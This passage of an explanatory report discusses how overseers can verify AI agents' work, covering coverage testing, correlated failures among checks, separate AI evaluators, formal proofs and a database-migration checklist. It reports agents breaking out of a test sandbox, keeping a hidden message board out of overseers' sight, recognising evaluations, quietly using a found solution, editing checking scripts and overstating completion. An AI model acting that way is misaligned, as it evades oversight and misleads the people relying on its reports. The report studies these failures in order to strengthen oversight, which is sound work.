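Where the rules are clear, a table can still show combinations that nobody has tried. Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* describes a case in which OpenAI instructed a model to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but the task text included an instruction to post them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model found a weakness in its closed test environment and posted to GitHub, although the Slack instruction had priority under OpenAI's published rules. A table that crossed the sources of conflicting instructions would have included this case. Hollander believes from public information that OpenAI had marked it for testing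 but never tested it, and says that he could be wrong.

Reference models are rarer than specifications. An agent that translates a program into another language can compare its results with those of the original, and engineering software can often be tested on problems with known answers. A new feature usually has neither an original nor known answers to check against. No program calculates the right conduct for every situation. A person or model has to judge, for instance, whether an AI chief executive withheld too much information, and one rule may override another. Hollander notes that self-driving cars pose both difficulties too, so the lack of an exact reference makes coverage-driven testing harder but doesn't rule it out.

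The necessary check may also not exist. According to the same August post, OpenAI's agents had been running a covert message board inside an internal store of software packages since early May 2026. OpenAI erased the board in July without knowing it was there, and the agents rebuilt it within days. Nobody noticed for months, which Hollander blames on a missing check rather than a lenient one. The scoreboards in OpenTitan missed bugs for the same reason, but a chip has a fixed list of output pins, which engineers can go through to find the ones nobody compares.

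### Repeatable behaviour

A chip simulation gives the same result each time if the design, test and seed stay the same, so engineers can replay a failure and confirm that they have fixed it. Most finished software is nearly as repeatable if the machine, data and timing also stay the same, but the rerun builds described earlier show that they often don't.

An agent's behavior varies even under identical conditions, because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. One successful run therefore can't close a cell in the coverage table, as it might for a chip, and the tester has to estimate a failure rate instead. By the rule of three, showing that the rate in one cell is below 1% takes 300 successes there without a failure. Each run exercises one in nine of the 135 combinations above, so showing this for every cell takes about 2,700 runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000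 takes about 270,000. That many runs is feasible for short conversations but not for simulations of a company over several months.

The same variation affects how testers handle failures. If an AI chief executive colludes with a competitor in one or two runs, Hollander would create many variants of those runs to learn how widespread the behaviour is, and then train the model on the whole area instead of the one case. Every correction also requires more testing of other behaviours. Chip engineers rerun their regression tests after a change, but they can often see which blocks the change affects. Further training can weaken a behaviour that the model learned earlier, and developers may not be able to predict which one.

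### Reacting to the test

A chip design behaves the same whether or not engineers are watching. Finished software normally does too, but the agent that wrote it may have seen the tests and fitted the code to them. Hidden tests largely remove this difference, as long as the agent can't find them.

A model's conduct is different because the model may recognise a test while taking it. Hollander points to Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, which found stronger internal signs that the model recognised an evaluation during training on coding tasks than in ordinary use. One coding agent found a finished solution in a project's history, recognised that its work would be graded, and used the solution without mentioning it in its report. Anthropic's automated monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. Hollander calls his reading of Anthropic's report very tentative.

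If a model misbehaved only when it saw no sign of a test, it could pass any number of tests, and the rule of three would bound its failure rate only in situations that look like tests. Hollander compares this with the difference between safety and security. Engineers can estimate how often a car will have an accident, but such rates aren't meaningful when a hacker is looking for the worst case. He thinks coverage works well for keeping a mostly well-behaved model well behaved, but much less well against a model that already works against its developers.

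For such a model, one might object, the only dimension that matters is whether it is being tested, and a test can never include the untested case. Hollander's answer is to make the cases harder to distinguish by varying the timing of prompts, the setup of the machine and other details that might give a test away. The first section's δ shows how much this could achieve. Let δ now measure how differently tests and real use appear to the model. The chance that the model misbehaves can then differ between them by at most δ:

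|P(misbehaves in use) − P(misbehaves in tests)| ≤ δ.

If δ is 0.01, a model that never misbehaves in tests could misbehave in at most 1% of real cases. But δ is hard to measure. Developers could train a program to distinguish tests from real use, and if it succeeded, they would know that δ was large. If it failed, a more capable model might still notice something the program had missed. Hollander expects an arms race in which developers must keep making tests more realistic as models improve.

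### Paying for the checks

New masks cost so much that chip companies can easily justify months of verification. A company can often repair a web page within minutes, so for much of the code agents write, it is sensible to accept more bugs and fix them after release. More checking before release is justified when the code can delete records, send payments or end up in a chip, because a later repair won't undo the damage.

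Correcting a model's conduct can take nearly as much work as making a new version of a chip. In the August post, Hollander describes returning to a version saved before the trouble began, changing the training, and repeating the reinforcement learning. He acknowledges that this may be slow and expensive, and suggests splitting the training into phases to find problems earlier. A developer can correct a model this way only if it still controls the model. If it has released a model for anyone to download, it can supply tests to people who modify the model but can't make them run the tests.

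The developer also may not face the consequences of what its model does. Makers of self-driving cars face investigations after accidents, and a serious accident can bankrupt them. In June 2026 Hollander saw no equivalent for AI, and feared that developers would put faster releases ahead of careful testing. He suggested making an identifiable person or company responsible for each agent's actions, so that a business using an AI chief executive would have to answer for what it did. Yuxin, a reader who works on robot safety, proposed that coverage tables could then serve as evidence that the business had taken reasonable care. Hollander agreed, but thought that in defence and general research it would be harder to identify who is responsible.

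## When is a second check independent of the first?

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of the faulty work that reaches them. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of the faulty work gets past both. If they miss exactly the same pieces, 10% gets past both and the second check adds nothing. In general, the share that gets past both is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m),

where m is the share that each check misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. With m at 10% and ρ at 0.5, 5.5% of the faulty work gets past both. Out of 1,000 faulty pieces, the first check lets 100 through. An independent second check would stop 90 of those, but this one stops only 45.

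Correlation matters even more when the checks are good. If each check misses 1% of faulty work and ρ is 0.1, about 0.11% of the faulty work gets past both, about eleven times as much as with independent checks.

Two checks that usually agree may still be independent in this sense, because most of their agreement may come from both accepting correct work. To estimate ρ, someone has to run both checks on the same faulty work and count how often both miss the fault.

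### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Two teams can make the same mistakes without ever talking to each other, because some problems are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for programs that separate teams write from one specification. For each input, let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. Two teams picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

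P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence would predict. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The same formula applies to reviewers looking for faults. Suppose 2 in every 11 faults are hard, and each of two reviewers misses a hard fault 55% of the time but never misses an easy one. Each reviewer then misses 10% of all faults, and 5.5% get past both. Their misses have a correlation of 0.5 even if they never communicate.

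Eckhardt and Lee studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority answer. In one of their invented examples, the average program fails on 1 input in 5,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model it takes seventeen. If more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

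The formula describes teams drawn at random from one population. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a particular pair of programs can fail together less often than independence predicts, because two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. This is a reason to choose checks that work in different ways, such as a screenshot and a database query, instead of more checks of the same kind.

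### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The decision depends on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them.

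Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, that would have happened on only about 126 cases. In two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

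One shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect this from the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved students from both universities. The two researchers thought that none of these faults came from an unclear specification, as they had already corrected the specification after an earlier experiment.

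Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the program was too small and the testing inadequate, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own later study, with six programs in six languages, only one pair was identical among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance.

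Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs can fail on the same input because of quite different faults, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. The six-program study had not reported how often its programs failed together. A NASA team that included one of the critics collected that data in an experiment with 20 programs and again rejected independence. This strongly supports Knight and Leveson, since the NASA programs came from a process close to the one the critics recommended.

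Voting can still help when programs' failures aren't independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average program failed on about 7 cases in 10,000, and the average vote of three programs failed on about 4 in 100,000. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about 1 in a million, so assuming independence would have overstated the system's reliability by a factor of roughly 40.

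The error is most serious where the target is very strict. For critical aircraft systems, American regulators in practice allow no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at such levels. By the rule of three, even showing that one system meets the target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

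### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to coding agents. They combined five harnesses with 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random cases.

More than half of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 cases, compared with the roughly 115 expected if their failures had been independent. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same cases, and in 87 of those pairs the programs came from different harnesses.

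Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. That circle can be far larger than necessary, for example when the points lie almost on a line.

Majority votes of three programs failed on 131 cases on average, while single programs failed on 387. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 cases and accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173. When two of three programs make the same mistake about the circle, the third can't outvote them. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed on any of the million cases, so comparing a faulty program with one of those would have exposed the mistake.

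In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to mix models. They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then let groups of the remaining programs vote. When all five programs in a group came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When the programs came from at least two models, the figure was 44%.

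Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked the model for an unconventional solution. Changing the programming language helped a little. The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where people would most want a second check.

Nogueira and colleagues used small or fairly old models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their calculation also treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so part of the overlap probably comes from hard tests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, rather than from anything the models have in common. Switching to a different model would not remove that part, because the hard tests would still be hard.

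Both experiments measured how models write programs, not how they review them. The results apply most directly when the second check is a second program whose output is used as the expected output of the first. They are less direct evidence about checks in which a model reads code or writes tests.

### What two checks can have in common

Besides the difficulty of the task, two checks can share several things that make them miss the same faults:

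| What they share | How a fault gets past both | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The reading of the specification | The code and the test both change the billing address when the customer meant the delivery address | Have someone work out the expected results without seeing the code |
| The view | Two reviewers look at the same screenshot of a "Saved" banner | Let one of them query the database |
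| The model or its training data | Two agents calculate the same wrong circle | Use a different model or a program with fixed rules |
| The author's explanation | A reviewer reads that a failing test is unrelated to the change and doesn't check | Have the reviewer reach a verdict before reading the explanation |
| The incentive | The author and the reviewer both answer to a manager who wants to release on Friday | Have the reviewer answer to someone else |

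Two checks can be separate in one respect and connected in another. In the OpenTitan experiment, the search of the recorded signals was separate from the design code, but the same model also wrote the assertions, so a misreading of the documentation could have affected both steps. If a different model checked the same screenshot, the two checks would still share the same evidence.

### A tester that never sees the code

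An experiment in the study of engineering software separates several of these at once. As the second section described, more than a quarter of the wrong programs in that study had passed tests that shared their mistakes. Hamdi and colleagues therefore split the work between two agents, a coder and a tester, and tried Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in each role.

The tester received the specification and a compiled version of the program that it could run. It never saw the coder's source code or conversation, so neither could influence its tests. It kept its tests from one version to the next and sent the coder written comments and the names of the failing tests. The coder did not receive the tests themselves, which made it harder to fit the program to them. Only the tester could approve a program for submission.

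In one run, Fable wrote a program that calculates how a rubber-like material deforms. Its first version matched a known solution with an error of about 10⁻¹¹. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. After a correction, 4 still failed. Astra then moved the object's whole boundary by the same amount. The interior should have moved with it, but a point inside ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the researchers' own tests.

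Each arrangement made five attempts at each of 17 tasks:

| | Astra codes, Fable tests | Fable codes, Astra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 79 of 85 | 75 of 85 |
| Wrong programs that the tester approved | 6 | 10 |
| Estimated chance that three attempts are all correct | 88.8% | 84.7% |
| The same chance when the coder wrote the program alone in one reply | 68.8% | 79.4% |

These were the best results in the study, but they don't show that independence was the reason. The researchers never let Astra or Fable work alone with the ability to run code, so the comparison in the last row adds both that ability and a separate tester. Running code can produce a gain of this size without a separate tester. GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of three correct attempts rose from 52.4% in single replies to 72.4% when it worked alone in OpenHands, the same 20-point gain as Astra's. A fair test would give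 one agent the same total budget as the pair and let it run and test its own code.

All six wrong approvals in the first arrangement and nine of the ten in the second came from the same two tasks. One asked for the formulas that describe how a certain triangular element deforms, and the other for a plate-bending program that needed those formulas. Only 4 of 75 single-reply attempts at the formulas, across 15 models, were correct. As Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, the coder and the tester both failed where the problem was hard for nearly every AI.

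On these two tasks, 15 of the 20 approved programs were wrong, compared with 1 of 150 on the other 15 tasks. A user who relied on the overall rate of wrong approvals, about 9%, would underestimate the risk on the two tasks and overestimate it on the others.

In the separate testing trials, both models' tests for those formulas had all been good. Yet in each arrangement, the tester approved a wrong version in four of five attempts. A tester may therefore do much better on faults researchers plant than on faults a coder makes.

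### A separate evaluator at Anthropic

A single agent built the retro video game in which the characters ignored the controls. In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of giving the same request to three agents. A planner expanded the request into a specification with 16 features, a generator wrote the program, and an evaluator clicked through the running game and checked the server and the database. The evaluator failed any stage that fell below a set standard. This time the player could move the character, although a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

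The engineer had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator helped, but it was also lenient at first. In early runs it identified real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer spent several rounds reading its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions. In Anthropic's experience, tuning a separate evaluator this way was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

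This evaluator was less independent than Hamdi and colleagues' tester. Before each stage, the evaluator and the generator negotiated what would count as finished, starting from the generator's proposal. Agreeing in advance makes it harder for the generator to lower the standard later. But if the generator has misunderstood a feature, its proposal may pass the misunderstanding on to the evaluator. Both agents also worked from the planner's specification, so a mistake in it would affect both.

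The three-agent version cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. The account covers a few runs, and the planner changed the task as well as the evaluation, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. The specific faults it caught are better evidence. In a later project, a music editor, the evaluator reported that the recording button switched on and off without capturing sound and users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

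The engineer also found that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do more tasks reliably by itself, so the evaluator was unnecessary for those tasks. The evaluator still helped on tasks at the limit of the model's ability, but a shared weakness is also most likely on those tasks, as the triangular element showed.

### When a person reviews the agent's work

A human reviewer doesn't share the agent's training but may still depend on what the agent writes. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports on an analysis of this risk by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. When an agent submits code, it also submits an account of what it did and why. Reviewers tend to accept this account, which makes even a skilled reviewer's check less independent.

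The researchers also describe a slower effect. Agents' code, tests and documentation accumulate in a project, and both agents and reviewers come to treat them as normal. If the agents consistently overlook something, their tests will miss it too, and a person who compares a new change with the rest of the project will find nothing unusual.

These risks are plausible, but the researchers didn't measure them. They applied safety methods from aviation and nuclear power to public descriptions of how AI companies work. An experiment could measure the first effect by giving two groups of reviewers the same faulty changes and showing only one group the agent's explanation. The explanation might also help reviewers find some faults, for instance by revealing that the agent had misread the request.

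### What safety standards separate

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems, software and hardware, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence requires checkers who did not develop the system and who form their own understanding of it. Managerial independence lets a separate organisation decide what to examine and how. Financial independence gives that organisation control of its own budget, so the developers can't end a review by cutting its funding. NASA has a separate verification programme that applies all three to its most critical software.

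ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in cars, requires reviewers to be more independent as the possible harm increases. Some reviews need only a different person, others need someone from a different team, and the strictest need someone from a different department or organisation, with separate management, resources and authority over release. DO-254, which covers electronic hardware in aircraft, requires independent verification for the two most critical classes of equipment.

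These rules deal mainly with incentives and with people checking their own work, and do much less about faults that are hard for everyone to avoid. Knight and Leveson's students worked alone, and many were strangers at universities about 3,000 miles apart, yet their programs still failed on the same inputs.

When the reviewer is an AI, a different organisation may not bring a different way of thinking to the work, though the rules also depend on that difference. A developer could hire an outside company with its own managers and budget, but that company could run the same model that wrote the code. The review would be managerially and financially independent but could still repeat the model's mistakes. A different model used in-house would probably share fewer mistakes with the first, but the developer could still overrule it or switch it off when a deadline approached.

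## Which checks should an overseer require before accepting an agent's work?

An overseer is whoever decides whether to accept an agent's work, such as a manager or a customer. The checks an overseer should require depend on how faulty work could be accepted by mistake and how much damage it would do.

### A remedy for each kind of false pass

An agent's own tests may never trigger a fault in its code. An overseer can have someone who hasn't seen the code write tests from the specification, and can keep those tests hidden from the agent until it delivers its work. For the address form, the tester might try addresses from several countries, including some with accented letters. The main drawback is the time this takes the tester. Hidden tests also become less useful over time, because an agent that is told about each failure and resubmits gradually learns what they contain. An overseer can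 save a few tests for a final run and replace any that the agent has learned about.

A fault may also occur without showing in the agent's view. Reading the stored state directly can reveal it. A checking program could submit an address through the form, then look up the customer's record using an account that can read the database but not change it. The query takes milliseconds, but someone has to know where the data should end up and give the program access to private records. The query also checks only that customer's record. To learn whether the form had changed another customer's address, the program would have to compare all the records before and after the submission. Emails and payments would need separate checks.

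If the agent may have misjudged what it saw, the expected results should come from a separate source, such as a hand calculation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the user has to check whether the tests match what they wanted, which replaces one kind of reviewing with another.

An overseer can get expected results with less effort from general properties, which should hold for every input. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had Claude work out such properties for functions in over 100 Python packages and test them on many generated inputs. One test checked that samples from a probability distribution were positive, as they must be for that distribution, and found that NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative ones.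 But a function that always returned 1 would also pass this test. Claude also got some properties wrong. It reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes gave a day other than Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function was using an older calendar. The researchers reviewed 50 reports and found that 56% described valid bugs.

### Tying a result to a version

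An overseer can catch stale evidence more mechanically, by comparing hashes of the tested code and the delivered code. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A test server can store each result with the hash of the code it tested. If the delivered code has a different hash, the result doesn't count and the tests must run again.

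Jarmak would also record the version of the tests and the environment they ran in, since an agent that can edit the tests can get a pass without improving the code. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026) describes a project in which agents translated a compiled video game back into readable code. Some agents tried to edit the checking script so it would skip their functions. The team moved the checks out of the agents' reach and used a hash to detect changes to the script.

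Calculating a hash takes almost no computing time, but rerunning slow tests after every small edit can take a lot. The hash also covers only the files used to calculate it, so it won't show a change in live data or in another company's service. And if the agent controls the test server, it can record a pass for any hash.

In Jarmak's scheme, an agent can report that its result is ready for someone else to check, but its report can never mark the job as complete. To show why this is needed, Jarmak cites an example from 1,750 runs by four models. One model submitted work in every one of its runs, but only 44% of those submissions solved the task.

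### Estimating how many faults remain

Planted faults, which chip engineers use to find gaps in a testbench, can also give a rough estimate of how many real faults the checks have missed. Suppose an overseer plants 50 faults in a copy of the agent's code, and the checks catch 40 of them along with 12 real ones. If the checks catch real faults at the same rate as planted ones, the number of real faults N satisfies

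N × 40/50 = 12,

so N is 15. About 3 real faults remain.

With numbers this small, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about eight, even if chance were the only source of error. A more serious problem is that planted and real faults often differ in how easy they are to find. Planted faults tend to be small changes to existing code, such as a minus in place of a plus, while real ones often come from missing code or a misread requirement.

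Suppose 30 of the planted faults produce wrong values and the checks catch them all, while the other 20 remove a required behaviour and the checks catch 10. If the 12 real faults the checks found include 6 of each kind, the estimated total becomes 6 + 12 = 18, which leaves 6 undetected instead of 3.

Even this estimate is probably too low, because the agent has usually already fixed the faults that were easiest to find. The planted faults also won't include any that come from a misunderstanding everyone shares.

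An overseer can make planted faults more realistic by putting back bugs that developers fixed in the past. Catching only 10 of 50 planted faults shows that the checks are weak, but even checks that catch all 50 may miss real faults, as happened with the formulas for the triangular element. The overseer should also run the checks on work known to be correct, to see how often they raise false alarms.

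### Comparing with a trusted older version

If an agent is replacing something that already works, the old version can supply the expected results. The overseer gives both versions the same starting data and inputs, then compares their outputs and everything they changed, including files, stored data and messages sent. CodeReport Global recommends fixing the clock and any random choices to the same values for both versions, so that they don't differ for harmless reasons. Ignoring fields that always differ, such as timestamps, also helps, but ignoring too many can hide faults.

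A computer can compare the versions on millions of inputs because nobody has to write the expected results by hand. Doing this earlier would have helped the video game project. After a month, four agents had translated about 80% of the game. It could start and load maps, but the code still contained wrong data types and layouts. The team later compiled each function and compared it byte by byte with the original.

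Most projects don't need a test this strict, since correct code can compile to different bytes. Passing it doesn't guarantee good code either. chrislewis.au's *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* advises that matching code should also look like something a developer of the time would plausibly have written.

The comparison treats the old version's bugs as requirements, and it can't check new features. It may also miss a difference on an input that nobody tries. For some work, a proof can cover those untried inputs too. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a program that reads text in Rocq, a language for writing proofs, and generates a theorem that any correct translation into Lean, another such language, must satisfy. AI models then translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook and proved the translations correct. According to Theorem, which develops AI for verifying programs, this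 took about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand.

### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic and Theorem announced in October 2026. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed generated data to a library and report any crash.

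EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each of 239 fuzz tests, that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way, some of which had gone undetected for years. Rocq's kernel, the part of the software that accepts only valid logical steps, checked the proofs, so an overseer doesn't have to trust Claude's judgment that a proof is right.

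The theorems assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor under a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover library functions that the fuzz tests never call. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86.

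### Is the theorem the right one?

A program can satisfy these theorems and still be useless. For example, a decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes the same problem in testing. Logic bugs, which break unwritten rules for how software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

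The fuzz tests serve as the specification here, and they may also be faulty. FuzzingBrain (2026) audited 586 fuzz tests from 70 projects in the same Google testing programme, OSS-Fuzz, and submitted 53 fixes. Repairing broken tests exposed two real bugs in the software. If a broken test never reaches the code it should exercise, a proof about that test is valid but nearly worthless, like the empty proofs in chip verification.

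Agents can prove stronger theorems. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that past messages stay secret if someone later steals a key. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because Lean checks them. But the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. A person reviewing 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours to read them.

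Bugs can also lie in code that a proof doesn't cover. Lean-zip, a file compression program, has proofs of its compression and decompression. The account quoted by jmason.ie (2026) reports that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the program's own code but revealed two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) explains that one was in the unproved code that reads the archive's headers. That code reserved as much memory as the file specified without checking the amount. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which every program written in Lean relies on.

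The proof checker can also have bugs. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed a version of Lean accepting a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*). Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the system. Their company sells this kind of work, but the examples above support their argument. An overseer who receives a proof should spend most of the review on the theorem's statement. One good test is to describe a clearly wrong behaviour, such as the empty file, and check whether the theorem rules it out.

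### The limits of human attention

Automated checks often give people more to review. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reported more than 23,000 possible security flaws in open-source software. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, according to Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects*. Expert reviewers in Maaz and colleagues' study took about an hour per bug. At that rate, one person would need more than ten years to review the rest.

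*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, argues that putting a person in charge of an agent doesn't by itself make the agent safe. The person has to understand what the agent can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and step in early enough. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. But if people have to review every action, the agent loses much of its value. An agent that is nearly always right can be even harder to oversee, because people stop expecting mistakes. A reviewer without enough time or authority may take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

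Passi and Singh base this on fieldwork, including in a computational biology laboratory, so they can't say how often reviewers miss faults. An overseer could measure this by occasionally planting faults in the work reviewers see.

Agents tend to write longer fixes than developers do, which leaves reviewers more to read. Wang and colleagues want agents to make reviewing easier, for example with visual previews and interactive summaries. Previews would help people notice when an agent has misunderstood them, but previews have the same gaps as screenshots. It makes more sense to let programs compare records and versions, and to save people's time for deciding what the work should do.

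### A database migration

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 200,000 customers to a new database. The agent writes a script, runs it, and reports that it has migrated all 200,000 and that every test passed. The new database does contain 200,000 customer records, but 1,200 customers are missing. While combining the customer list with a list of phone numbers, the script dropped 1,200 people who had no number and copied another 1,200 twice because they had two. This query finds the missing customers:

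```sql
SELECT customer_id FROM old_customers
EXCEPT
SELECT customer_id FROM new_customers;
```

It lists every customer number that is in the old database but not in the new one. Counting the records for each number would find the duplicates.

How much more the overseer should check depends on what the company will do with the data. The stakes are low if the new database only feeds an internal sales chart and the old one stays in use. They are high if the company's website will run on the new database and the company plans to delete the old one.

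| Check | Error it would catch | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare customer numbers in both databases | Missing, extra or duplicated customers | Yes | Yes |
| Compare the hash of the script that ran with the hash of the tested script | An edit made after the tests passed | Yes | Yes |
| Compare all fields that should not change | Shortened names, garbled accents, dates that are a day off | Yes | Yes |
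| Look through the log of outgoing email | Welcome messages sent to existing customers | Yes | Yes |
| Work out converted fields by hand, without seeing the script | A blank marketing choice recorded as consent | 20 customers | 300 random customers, plus unusual cases |
| Send the same requests to the old and new systems | Website code that shows the wrong address | No | Yes |
| Pause changes to the old database and compare again | Changes that customers made during the copying | No | Yes |
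| Restore a backup on a machine the agent can't reach | A backup that is incomplete or doesn't work | No | Yes |

The first four checks take little human time because a program can do nearly all of the work. The hand calculation takes much longer, ten hours for 300 customers at two minutes each. If all 300 are correct, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, which could still mean errors for 2,000 customers. The high-stakes version therefore also needs deliberately chosen cases, such as customers with a blank marketing choice. In the low-stakes version, finding 20 customers correct rules out only errors that affect more than about 14% of records.

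A check is worth running if it prevents more damage on average than it costs. Suppose 5% of such migrations still have a serious fault after the quicker checks, and the ten-hour check would catch half of those faults. If a fault would cost the company $100,000, the check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $2,500 on average, which probably justifies the ten hours. With the same percentages, a ten-hour check of a sales chart would save only $25 on average if a faulty chart would cost $1,000.

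The backup needs to be on a separate machine because an agent that can delete a database may be able to delete its backup too. Jarmak describes an incident in which an agent had access to both the database and its recovery data, and points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove that access.

The agent's completion report should start from the company's requirements instead of the tests that happened to run. Part of it might look like this:

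| Requirement | Evidence | Not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer appears exactly once | Customer numbers match in both databases | Nothing known |
| Marketing choices stay the same | 300 random customers and 12 unusual cases, worked out by hand | Accounts that the company merged before 2019 |
| The website shows the right data | 50,000 requests gave the same answers in both systems | The mobile app |
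| The company can undo the migration | None | Restoring the backup |

A program can fill in the evidence and the hashes from the test server's records, which leaves the agent less room to overstate what it did. The company should supply the list of requirements, because an agent can't report that it failed to meet a requirement it doesn't know about. Anthropic did something similar when it published the specifications for programs it had failed to prove correct.

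Given this report, the overseer should not delete the old database until someone has restored the backup. The mobile app and the merged accounts are also easy to test now that someone has listed them. The company could then keep the old database read-only for another month, so it can still repair an error that none of the checks covered.
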